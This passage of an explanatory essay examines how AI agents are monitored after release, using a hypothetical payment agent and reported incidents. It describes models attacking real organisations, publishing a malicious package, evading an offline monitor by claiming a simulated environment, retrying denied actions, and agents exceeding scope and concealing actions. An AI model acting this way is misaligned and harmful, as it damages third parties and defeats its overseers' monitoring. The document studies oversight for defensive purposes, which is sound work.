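After a full release, the office agent completes 300,000 real tasks in a day and a half, dealing with suppliers who answer its emails and fraudsters who adapt to its habits. The developer can use a random sample of these tasks to estimate the harm rate in real use over the sampled period, without assuming that scripted tasks resemble real ones.

### What counts as monitoring

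Rao and colleagues define monitoring as any measurement people make once a system is at least partly in operation. They sort monitoring into six categories, which the table applies to the office agent.

| Category | What it checks | Example for the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of invoices paid to the right account |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure | Payment calls that time out |
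| Human factors | Whether people get good, understandable results | Whether staff read a payment summary before approving it |
| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse | Emails containing planted instructions |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Whether the agent keeps the records that tax law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects beyond the individual user | Late payments to small suppliers across thousands of companies |

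A company can monitor its agent closely and still learn little about safety. A payment tool that responds 99.99% of the time may still be sending money to the wrong people. A claim about harm has to rest on measurements that would detect that harm, and the available methods differ a good deal in what they can detect.

### Checks on actions and on whole trajectories

Some checks have to happen before the agent acts. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues that the need for real-time checks depends on how serious a failure would be, whether anyone could undo it and how much freedom the agent's design allows. The office agent's payments are hard to reverse, so checking them afterwards is too late for the first victim, though a wrong calendar entry can be corrected later.

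Anthropic uses a second model to check each action before it runs. A fast filter first decides whether to block or allow the action, and the model reasons at length only if the filter flags it. The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's own messages, so the agent's justifications don't influence the decision. A log of these checks can show that every action taken in a given period passed a stated test, and how often the agent attempted something the checker recognised as harmful.

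Checking actions one at a time can miss a problem in a sequence whose steps each look acceptable, so OpenAI added a monitor for whole trajectories to its long-running model. Huo and colleagues note that many failures are visible in the trajectory but not in the final output. They recommend automatic alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls and repeated failed steps, and regular expert inspection of a sample of trajectories.

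AI companies also review their internal agents' transcripts after the fact, using automated monitors to flag suspicious ones for people to examine. OpenAI and Anthropic test how much these systems catch by feeding them synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm the companies fear. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that the published results don't give outsiders enough information to judge the systems. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the synthetic attacks, but not how many then pass later filters and reach a human reviewer. GovAI also wants companies to publish the share of outputs they monitor, the share of attacks that reviewers escalate and the delay before detection.

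Multiplying these figures gives the share of harmful trajectories that the whole system catches. Suppose the office agent's monitors read 90% of trajectories and flag 80% of the harmful ones they read, and reviewers recognise 90% of those. The system then catches about 65%. If reviewers confirmed 13 harmful trajectories in a week, the developer could estimate that about 20 had occurred, provided the synthetic attacks resembled the real harm.

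### Reviewing a random sample

Flagged trajectories are a good place to look for failures, but reviewers need a random sample to estimate how often they occur, because flags determine which trajectories people would otherwise see.

Suppose the agent does harm in one task in 10,000. That is at least ten times the rate its developer promised, and amounts to 20 harmful actions a day. Reviewers read 2,000 randomly chosen tasks a day, 1% of the total, and recognise every harmful action they read. By the rule of three, they have to read about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful action. That takes about 15 days, during which the agent takes about 300 harmful actions. On average, reviewers would see their first harmful action after about five days, when the agent has taken about 100.

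The toll does not depend on how rare the harm is. If p is the harm rate, N the number of tasks a day and f the share that reviewers read, then

days needed ≈ 3 / (pfN)

harmful actions by then ≈ pN × 3 / (pfN) = 3/f

If the agent did harm in one task in 100,000, the reviewers would need 150 days instead of 15, and the agent would still have done harm about 300 times by then. Faster or more careful review would not change that number. The developer can reduce it only by having people review a larger share of the tasks.

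### Releasing in stages

Reviewing a larger share of tasks takes much less work if the agent handles fewer of them. The next table keeps the harm rate at one in 10,000 and review capacity at 2,000 tasks a day, but varies the size of the release.

| Share of tasks given to the agent | Tasks a day | Share reviewed | Harmful actions in 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 100% | 3 |
| 5% | 10,000 | 20% | 15 |
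| 25% | 50,000 | 4% | 75 |
| 100% | 200,000 | 1% | 300 |

Software companies have released ordinary programs this way for years. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes sending a small part of the traffic to a new version, the "canary", while the old version handles the rest as a control group. In its example, the new version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so 1% of all requests fail. According to Google Cloud, the navigation company Waze estimates that such releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. Waze's own estimate concerns software whose failures often produce an error message. An AI system's mistakes can be harder to detect, because an action such as a payment to the wrong account usually produces a confirmation.

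The control group lets the developer separate the effect of the new version from everything else that changed. If the office agent's error rate rose in the last week of March, the cause might be a new version or the invoices that pile up at the end of a quarter. For this reason, Google considers a simple before-and-after comparison risky. It also advises running the canary long enough to receive a representative mix of requests, which for an office would mean at least one month-end.

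Comparison groups are best at catching problems that are fairly common. By a calculation like Kaur's for benchmarks, the developer would need about 185,000 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new version had doubled the harm rate from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. With 5% of the traffic, the new version would take more than 18 days to handle that many tasks, and the developer would need a way to judge each one.

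A staged release can expand an agent's permissions as well as its audience. In November 2025, Anthropic expanded its browser agent from a research preview to all Max plan subscribers. The agent later became available on every paid plan and no longer had to ask for approval of every action, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. Between these releases, Anthropic collected prompt injection attacks, including some found by monitoring real use, and trained its models and safeguards on them. In Anthropic's current test, without additional safeguards, attacks that reached the model succeeded 17.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Claude Opus 5. Other attacks used in training came from automated attackers and hired red teams, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from monitoring.

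A developer can also run the agent in parallel with the existing staff without exposing anyone to its actions. The agent reads the same live mail as the clerks and proposes payments, but the harness blocks them. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) proposes a framework that can use this "shadow" traffic as well as live traffic. Other work on agents rarely considers shadow traffic. Shadow running can establish how often the agent's proposals match the clerks' decisions on current, real inputs. It cannot follow a task much past the first disagreement, because suppliers cannot reply to emails that the agent proposed but did not send.

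### A drift test, step by step

Once the agent is in full use, the developer will want to know if it gets worse. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test for this that ignores harmless changes and lets the developer check the results continuously. For the office agent, it would work as follows.

1. The developer chooses what to count, such as harmful actions, how large an increase to tolerate and how high a chance of ever raising a false alarm to accept. Here these are 0.1 percentage points and 5%.
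2. From the results before release, the developer calculates an upper limit on the original harm rate. With half of the 5% assigned to this step, 3,000 clean tasks give a limit of about 0.123%.
3. After each reviewed task in use, the developer recalculates a lower limit on the current harm rate, with the other half of the 5% as its chance of ever being too high.
4. If the lower limit rises above 0.223%, which is the original upper limit plus the tolerance, the test raises an alarm.

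If the harm rate has not risen by more than the tolerance, a false alarm can occur only if at least one of the two limits is wrong. Each limit has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the test runs.

The third step needs a limit that stays reliable however often the developer checks it. An ordinary 97.5% limit has a 2.5% chance of being wrong at each check, so the chance of at least one error grows over thousands of checks. One of the methods Podkopaev and Ramdas use avoids this by treating the test as a bet. In a simple version, an imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the harm rate is above 0.223%. Each harmful action multiplies the stake by about 4.5, and each clean task shrinks it by about 0.8%. If the harm rate is exactly 0.223%, the gains and losses cancel out on average, and if it is lower, the gambler tends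 to lose. In either case, the chance that the stake ever reaches 40 is at most one in 40, or 2.5%. The developer can therefore check after every task and raise the alarm when the stake reaches 40.

If an update increased the office agent's harm rate to 1%, this test would typically raise an alarm after about 500 reviewed tasks, or six hours' worth. It would not be expected to detect a harm rate of one in 10,000, which is far below 0.223%, because the baseline of 3,000 tasks is too small to show that such a rate is an increase. Good tests before release make monitoring more sensitive. With a baseline of 300,000 clean replays and a tolerance of one in 100,000, the test would typically detect a rate of one in 10,000 after about 51,000 reviewed tasks, or 25 days' worth.

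When conditions keep changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas track the average risk since monitoring began, so months of good results can hide a sudden decline. They suggest starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm when any test detects a decline. The developer then controls the average time between false alarms instead of the chance of ever having one.

The test also needs someone to judge whether each reviewed task did harm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) builds on the same running average but supplements scarce human or expert labels with a model's predictions. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) ran a cheap AI judge on every item and an expensive one on a sample. This combination detected a decline confined to one topic at about a third of the cost of using the expensive judge throughout. When Li pooled all the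 topics, it missed a mild decline of this kind at every budget. The office agent's developer should likewise track different kinds of task separately, such as foreign and domestic invoices.

An AI judge can itself change when its supplier updates it. To detect this, Li had the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled items. The monitored system cannot affect those items, so a change in their scores must come from the judge. In all 60 runs, the method correctly identified one unannounced change of judge, whereas a common rolling test raised false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

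Other drift tests look for any change, harmful or not. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) applied monitors of this kind to notes drafted by an AI scribe at a San Francisco hospital system, and to doctors' edits of them, from the 60 days before and after a known update. The monitors learned during use what kind of change to look for, and detected the update faster than monitors with a fixed target. One showed that doctors less often needed to restructure notes or cut unnecessary content after the update, and many rheumatologists agreed that the update had improved the notes. The monitors established that something had changed, which is useful because suppliers often do not announce such updates, but people then had to find out whether the change mattered.

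### Incident reports and field studies

Some harm shows up outside the agent's logs. A supplier who never receives a payment will complain to the office, and a confidential message may come to light only when its recipient mentions it. Huo and colleagues advise developers to give users a way to report such problems and to match each report with the trajectory behind it. A confirmed report proves that a kind of failure can happen in real use, but it doesn't show how often, for the same reasons that published failures don't.

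METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases in which agents knowingly exceeded their intended scope or concealed what they had done. In 25 incidents, the agent did both. No agent in these incidents effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all of them if developers used it. This is encouraging for known incidents, but an incident in which the agent erased the evidence would be less likely to reach the collection.

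Field studies describe how people use a system, including when nothing goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls that its customers' software had requested from its models. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Another Claude model made these classifications, and Anthropic often could not tell whether an action was real or part of a test. Because Anthropic saw the calls one at a time, it also could not reconstruct an agent's full sequence of actions.

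Anthropic could follow complete sessions of its own coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 previous sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening. A pre-release test in which a person approved every action would therefore represent new users better than experienced ones. A developer can use these figures, which it could hardly have obtained before release, to decide which operating conditions its tests should reproduce, but they don't measure harm.

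### The precedent of drug safety

Medicine has much longer experience looking for rare harm in products that passed their tests. A drug trial with 3,000 patients has the same statistical limit as a test with 3,000 scripted tasks, so regulators keep collecting reports from doctors and patients after approving a drug or vaccine.

RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, went on sale in the United States in 1998. In the trials, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 unvaccinated infants had developed intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel. The difference was small enough to be due to chance. By July 1999, after about 1.5 million doses, the national reporting system had received 15 reports of the condition in vaccinated infants, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended suspending the vaccine. The manufacturer withdrew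 it that October. Later studies estimated the risk at roughly one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, the same rate as in the office agent's example.

The reports pointed to a possible problem, but investigators could not calculate that rate from them because nobody knew how many cases doctors had failed to report. They had to compare infants who had the condition with similar infants who did not, and check which of them had received the vaccine. Monitoring worked here because it combined a wide but unreliable source with a narrower and more careful one. An agent's developer could do the same by using complaints to find a type of failure and a random sample of trajectories to measure how often it occurs.

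The vaccine was easier to monitor than an AI system because doctors could recognise the condition and every dose contained the same product. An office might not notice a misdirected payment for months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

### The strongest claim monitoring can support

Suppose the reviewers read 2,000 randomly chosen tasks a day for 150 days and find no harmful action. That makes 300,000 clean tasks, as many as the developer's promise requires. The developer could then state with 95% confidence that the agent took harmful actions the reviewers could recognise in at most one task in 100,000, but only for those 150 days and the offices where it worked. The agent would have handled 30 million tasks in that time, so this result still allows for such actions in up to about 300 of them.

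This is a much better basis for trust than 300,000 clean scripted tasks, since the suppliers, the fraudsters and the tools were all real. But it covers only a past period and the conditions that held then. If the developer updates the model every 30 days, each version will have only 60,000 reviewed tasks behind it, enough for an upper limit of one in 20,000. To support the original promise for each version, the reviewers would have to read 10,000 tasks a day for all 30 days.

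## What can monitoring after release not establish?

After 150 days in which reviewers found no harmful action, the office agent's developer can put an upper limit on harm that reviewers could recognise, in tasks they could sample, during that period. This limit leaves out many kinds of harm, and reading more tasks would not extend it to all of them.

### Harm that the logs do not reveal

A log records what the agent read, wrote and did, but not whether an invoice was genuine. Suppose a fraudster's company bills an office for printer toner that never arrives, and a careless employee has approved a matching purchase order. The agent's log would look the same as it would for an honest supplier, so every reviewer would mark the task as clean. Somebody would have to check the stockroom to discover the fraud.

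Anthropic ran into a related problem when it tested its own monitors on three of the four incidents in which its models attacked real organisations, to see whether the monitors would have caught them. One monitor works offline, reading transcripts after the event. Claude Opus 4.8 flags suspicious activity, and a second filter narrows down the flags. Anthropic designed this monitor mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, but also relies on it to catch unusually reckless actions.

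The monitor would have caught Claude Opus 4.7, because it flagged about half of the model's actions during the attack. It would probably have missed Claude Mythos 5, whose incident worried Anthropic most, because it flagged only about 1% of that model's actions. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

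The monitor flagged the third incident, which involved an unreleased research model, only because the model noticed the harm it had done and wrote about it in its reasoning. The monitor flagged none of the tool calls or results, perhaps because the transcript without the reasoning did not make it clear that anyone had been harmed. Hiding the reasoning from the monitor would therefore not have worked for this model. To catch all three incidents, Anthropic would have needed to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and to deal with the false alarms from both. Three incidents are too few to estimate what share of such behaviour the monitor catches.

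Mythos 5's stated reasoning also influenced the people who investigated it. In July, Anthropic reported that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their stated reasoning.

### Harm that appears later

Other harm becomes visible only after a delay. Rao and colleagues cite research that found that the correct labels needed to check a system in use are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". A supplier who has not received a payment may take weeks to complain, and the office may then need more time to find out what happened.

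Suppose it takes 90 days to be sure a payment was correct. On day 150, the developer would have final results only for tasks from the first 60 days. At 2,000 reviewed tasks a day, that is 120,000 tasks, so the upper limit would be one harmful action in 40,000 tasks instead of one in 100,000. Results for the last tasks would not arrive until day 240.

Some harm may never show up in any single case. Rao and colleagues quote researchers who ask how incident reports could capture harm that is spread across thousands of people and perhaps unobservable in each one. For example, the office agent might pay large invoices first and small suppliers three days later than clerks used to. Few suppliers would complain, and a reviewer would see only payments that arrived on time. Across thousands of companies, however, the delay could force many small suppliers to borrow money. To detect this, someone would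 have to compare the suppliers with similar ones whose customers do not use the agent, and the agent's logs contain no such comparison.

### What a search of old transcripts can miss

Developers can search their stored transcripts again when they learn of a new kind of harm. Anthropic's searches show that this can work, but they also show why a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret.

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out the set that held the fourth incident, so reading every one of them carefully would not have revealed it. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to carry out the search in order to disclose any incidents quickly. Staff came across the missing set only while collecting material for METR.

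The second search covered about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

This is fairly strong evidence that no similar attack remains in those transcripts. The search recovered every case Anthropic already knew about, although Anthropic designed it with those cases in mind. But 481 million can't be used as the number of clean trials in the rule of three, because the initial scan set aside about 98% of the transcripts before Claude looked for harm. If an office agent sent money to the wrong account through an internal payment tool, its transcript might contain no web address, and the scan could have set it aside.

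### When most alarms are false

A developer cannot have people read 200,000 tasks a day, but it can have an automated monitor read them all and pass suspicious ones to reviewers. Suppose the office agent does harm in one task in 10,000, or 20 tasks a day. A monitor that flags 90% of the harmful tasks and 1% of the harmless ones will produce about 18 true alarms and 2,000 false ones a day, so fewer than one alarm in 100 will be correct.

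If p is the harm rate, s is the share of harmful tasks that the monitor catches and a is the share of harmless tasks that it flags, then

share of alarms that are true = ps / [ps + (1 − p)a]

For half of the alarms to be true, the monitor could flag only about one harmless task in 11,000. If the agent did harm in one task in 100,000, the limit would be about one in 111,000. A safer agent therefore needs a monitor with a lower false alarm rate to keep the same share of alarms true.

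False alarms also accumulate over long tasks. If a monitor checks each action separately and wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000, it will flag about 4% of harmless tasks with 40 actions, assuming its errors are independent. The office agent would trigger nearly 8,000 false alarms a day at that rate.

The monitor with 2,000 false alarms is still useful. The developer's reviewers can read about 2,000 tasks a day, so they could check nearly all the alarms and find about 18 harmful actions a day, compared with one every five days in a random sample. But they would then have no time to review a random sample, which they need to estimate how much harm the monitor misses.

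Reviewers may also stop taking alarms seriously. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that when monitors flagged flawed training environments, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now making it harder to dismiss a flag. These reviewers were checking training environments rather than a released agent's actions, but someone who has just read 100 false alarms about invoices could easily make the same mistake with the next alarm.

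### Harm that nobody can undo

Mythos 5 published a malicious package to a public registry, which removed it automatically after about an hour. Anthropic reports that by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run the package, and the model had obtained credentials from one of them. A monitor that raised an alarm the next morning could have helped the victims change their passwords, but it could not have prevented the break-in.

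A company may accept small harms in order to learn how its agent behaves. It can refund a supplier and correct the fault. But if one action could ruin the company or expose thousands of people's medical records, monitoring would reveal the fault only after the disaster had happened.

A clean record gives little reassurance about such events. Suppose reviewers read all 30 million tasks that the office agent completed in 150 days and found no ruinous payments. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of one in 10 million tasks. At 200,000 tasks a day, the record would be consistent with one ruinous payment about every 50 days.

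The developer could learn more by counting near misses, such as very large payments that the agent attempted but the bank refused. Near misses are more common than disasters, so reviewers could estimate their rate sooner. But to estimate the rate of disasters from them, the developer would need to know how often a near miss turns into a disaster, and they cannot learn that from a record with no disasters in it.

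### When the agent or its surroundings change

Monitoring covers real tasks, but new tools and users weaken its evidence for the same reason they weaken evidence from tests. If, on day 151, the developer added a file-sharing tool or began selling the agent to law firms, the record from the first 150 days would contain no examples of that work.

The record may also fail to show a change that has already begun. Suppose the agent does no harm for 145 days, and then a new kind of fraud raises its harm rate to one in 10,000. It would take about 100 harmful actions in the last five days, but reviewers reading 2,000 tasks a day would have a 37% chance of seeing none of them. The developer's claim about the full 150 days would still be correct, since 100 harmful actions in 30 million tasks is one in 300,000, but it would be a poor guide to the harm rate the next day.

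A long clean record also provides little evidence about conditions that never arose. If no skilled fraudster attacked the agent in those 150 days, the record doesn't show how well the agent resists one. Testers can stage such an attack, so a test can sometimes provide evidence that months of real use do not.

Monitoring may become less effective. Participants in the workshops held by Rao and colleagues struggled to keep up with suppliers' rapid releases and to make sure they could monitor new features before using them. A monitor designed to spot suspicious payments, for example, might not recognise a confidential file. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that allow people to monitor frontier models are weakening, some faster than the UK AI Security Institute had expected. The office agent's developer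 would therefore have to remeasure its monitor's 90% detection rate whenever it adopted a new model.

### Systems that the developer cannot see

Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The developer then receives no logs and cannot withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. A participant in Rao and colleagues' workshop described such models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". OpenAI could replace its sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days because the model ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. If people had been running their own copies, each person would have had to decide whether to replace theirs.

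A developer that keeps its weights private may still see only part of what its model does. Companies that build products on the model often know more than the developer about how it is used, and may not share that information. Employees may also use AI services at work through personal accounts, which their employer cannot monitor.

Suppose one-fifth of the office agent's tasks take place at companies that run it on their own servers and share no logs. Even a perfect record on the other tasks could not alone show that the agent fails on fewer than 20% of all tasks. The developer could estimate the failure rate on those companies' tasks by assuming that the agent behaves the same way everywhere, but companies may withhold logs because they are banks or hospitals, where the agent's tasks and the consequences of its mistakes are different.

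A developer's monitoring of its own systems can also have gaps. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic monitored some of its high-risk tests as they ran, but generally had automated monitors review only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. It says this monitoring missed some evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. The four incidents all took place in a partner's test environment. Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

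### Why developers see less than they could

Better logs and more reviewers would close some of these gaps, but Rao and colleagues list several barriers to getting them, including privacy. The office agent reads salary letters, medical notes and contracts, and its customers may not want strangers to read them. The developer could hide names and account numbers from reviewers, but then the reviewers could not check whether a payment went to the right account. Rao and colleagues add that the times and details of an agent's actions can reveal who a user is even after the user's name is removed. Even when a company wants to share its logs, the law may require the consent of the people mentioned in them.

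Cost also limits monitoring. If it takes three minutes to read one of the office agent's tasks carefully, reading 2,000 tasks a day takes 100 hours, which is more than 12 full-time reviewers can do. Reading the 10,000 tasks a day needed to support the promise for each monthly version would take more than 60 reviewers. The workshop participants warned that companies may decide not to monitor because of the expense, and that long agent tasks are especially expensive to monitor. Automated monitors are cheaper, but large ones use a lot of computing power, and somebody still has to check their alarms.

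The records are often fragmented. The office agent's model, harness, mailbox and payment tool may run on different companies' computers and keep separate logs. If the clocks are out of sync or one log is missing, a reviewer may not be able to tell which email led to which payment. A commentary in Tech Policy Press recommends a shared format that records which model an agent called, which tools it used and which data it accessed, with privacy protections included from the start. This would make it easier to follow an agent across systems, but it would not show real-world outcomes, such as whether the toner arrived.

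Developers could learn from one another's incidents, but the data are poor. Rao and colleagues report that companies have little incentive to disclose incidents and that much of the information is proprietary. No central body receives reports, and existing databases use different criteria for what counts as an incident. Participants also complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. If another company's agent had already fallen for the toner fraud, the office agent's developer might never hear about it.

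### Monitors that can stop an action

Many of these limits apply to monitors that only observe. A monitor that can hold an action before it takes effect lets the developer prevent some harm without having to see it happen first. If the monitor holds an honest payment by mistake, a person can release it, which is easier than recovering a fraudulent payment that has gone through.

After its incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic tested its new blocking monitors against the incidents, they reliably caught the behaviour. This result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch failures nobody has seen yet, because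 Anthropic built them to catch behaviour it had already seen.

Claude Code's auto mode, a monitor that Anthropic did not build for these incidents, gives a better indication of how blocking handles unexpected behaviour. It checks each proposed action that the user has not allowed in advance. If it denies an action, the agent learns the reason and can try something else. After three denials in a row, the user has to decide. Anthropic calculated how many of each model's actions auto mode would have denied, and ran a few experiments to see what the models did after a denial.

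| Model | Share of actions denied | What the model did after a denial |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Often tried similar actions, which auto mode denied again |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Generally stopped attacking the real company and kept gathering information |
| Internal research model | 7% | Rarely continued the attack |

Anthropic believes that auto mode would have stopped the first two attacks but might not have stopped the third. The research model's actions looked unusually like an ordinary hacking exercise, and Anthropic had instructed auto mode not to block intended exercises. A blocking monitor, like an offline one, can act only on harm it detects. It may have less evidence than an offline monitor, because it has to decide before anyone can see the consequences.

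False alarms also become more disruptive, since each one interrupts legitimate work. Anthropic's hacking tests use neither auto mode nor the classifiers that block hacking in its released models, because both flag too many actions. The classifiers would have stopped all three attacks, but they would also have stopped the exercises at the start, because the instructions described an attack.

A monitor, however accurate, can also block only the actions that it checks. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced classifiers to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026.

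Verma (2026) objects more broadly to relying on containment, arguing in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that people's ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do, and that nobody can contain or control what they cannot see. However, some restrictions do not depend on detection. A payment tool that refuses any transfer above £1,000 limits the damage from each payment without having to recognise fraud, although it would still allow many small fraudulent payments.

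For the office agent, a blocking monitor with the same error rates as before would stop 18 of the 20 harmful actions each day. The two that got through would put the harm rate at one in 100,000, the limit that the developer promised to stay below. The monitor would also hold up about 2,000 harmless tasks a day until somebody released them. If the agent made up to three attempts at each harmful action, and each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting past the monitor, about 27% of the harmful actions would succeed, or about five a day. To find out whether the true number is closer to two or five, the developer would still have to review a random sample of the actions that the monitor allowed.

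## What else could justify calling such a system safe?

Testing and monitoring, however extensive, give the office agent's developer evidence only about tasks the agent has already done. To promise that the agent will be safe on future tasks, the developer also needs a reason to expect that those tasks will resemble the past ones, or that the agent can do little damage if they don't.

### Limiting what the agent can do

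A developer can narrow its safety claim until the evidence supports it. Engineers of self-driving cars do this by defining an operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds and weather conditions in which a car may drive itself. The office agent's domain might similarly be limited to paying accounts already in a company's supplier records, up to £5,000 a day for each company. A clerk would handle all other payments. The bank could hold each of the agent's payments for 24 hours so that a clerk could cancel it.

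Some limits support a safety claim without any assumption about how the agent behaves. If the payment tool enforces the daily cap, then

greatest loss from payments = daily cap × days until somebody stops the agent

A company that stopped the agent after five days could lose at most £25,000, even if every payment in that time went to a thief. The developer would still have to test the payment tool, but the tool is an ordinary program that enforces a simple rule.

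Limits on the system's actions have to be enforced outside the model. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl and Maisel, 2026) describes a system that turns an agent's instructions and a company's written policies into formal permission rules. A separate program then checks each action against the rules. An instruction planted in an email may change which actions the model requests, but the program still checks them against the same rules.

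The main objection is that limits make an agent less useful. Mondl and Maisel point out that agents often need more privileges to complete complex tasks, and that each privilege gives attackers more to exploit. If 3% of the office agent's tasks fell outside its limits, clerks would have to handle 6,000 tasks a day. The loss of usefulness can be much greater. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of ways to specify and enforce safe behaviour. In one study of customer-service tasks, a safeguard stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe ways to proceed. In most settings, they finished fewer than one task in 20 correctly and without a violation. Newer methods have done better.

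Some boundaries are also hard to detect. A program can easily check whether an account number is in a list, but not whether an email belongs to "ordinary office work". *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes SMIRK, an automotive system whose developers paired its safety case with a monitor for unfamiliar inputs. A monitor like this might catch an invoice in a strange format, but it would be less likely to catch a fraudulent invoice that looked normal.

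### Proving that an agent follows rules

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of safety-critical AI provide mathematical guarantees. Their approach needs a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not. The paper cites bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later reduced failures to less than 0.4% per decade.

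The obvious objection is that a proof holds only for its model of the world. A model of the office agent's surroundings would have to include suppliers, clerks and fraudsters, and nobody can predict exactly what they will do. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps, then the system meets its specification in the real world with a probability of at least

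(1 − ε)ⁿ

For a 40-step task, keeping the office agent to the promised rate of fewer than one harmful action in 100,000 tasks would require an ε of at most about one in four million. The developer would need evidence for that figure from real offices, which would again take a very large and representative sample.

They also argue that if an AI system could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, accurate world models must be possible. That argument doesn't help with the office agent, which can pay the wrong account without understanding its surroundings well. Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit, so people can examine them and monitor whether they hold.

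Recent progress has come from proving much less. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks whether an agent's plan follows a company's written rules. A language model helps translate the rules into logic, and people correct the translation. For each task, the agent writes a plan with explicit branches, such as what to do if a customer booked more than 24 hours ago. Before the agent acts, a verifier checks that every tool call will have valid inputs, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the rules. During the task, a monitor blocks any call that would break a rule, and the agent can use the plan to see what else it could do.

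A rule for the office agent might be:

for every payment p, there is an earlier lookup q of the same supplier's record, and the account number in p comes from the result of q

A rule that the agent may pay only the account number in a supplier's record would stop it from paying a number it had read in an email. But if a fraudster tricked a clerk into changing the record, the agent could follow the rule and still pay the fraudster.

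On 207 tasks with each of four models, Soteria allowed no violations of its rules, while every alternative allowed some. With Claude Opus 4.6, it completed 88% of airline tasks and 90% of retail tasks without a violation, compared with 56% and 47% for the best alternatives. On a set of file and document tasks, it completed only 19%, while the same model without safeguards completed 30%, though it broke a rule in most of them. Soteria also cost about two and a half times as much per airline task as running the model without safeguards.

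The finding of no violations covers only the 24 to 41 rules that He and colleagues wrote for each set of tasks. While checking their results, they found rules that they had translated wrongly or left out, and corrected them. A company would need to find such gaps before its agent caused harm. Language models can't yet translate the rules reliably on their own. Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark on which only 25% to 34% of models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

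The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme on formal guarantees, which originally aimed to show that powerful AI should operate only behind mathematically verified "gatekeepers". Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The programme now puts more money into general tools for modelling and proof, and its applied work starts with cybersecurity. This is a promising choice because a computer program can be modelled much more exactly than an office.

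### Arguments that combine the evidence

A safety case can combine proofs, limits, tests and monitoring. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out how to make one for advanced AI. The developer defines the whole system and the deployment decision, lists the outcomes to prevent, and justifies its assumptions about the setting. It then divides the system into parts and assesses the risk from each part alone and from the parts acting together. The framework concerns catastrophes, but its four kinds of argument also apply to smaller harms.

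| Argument | What the developer claims | For the office agent |
|---|---|---|
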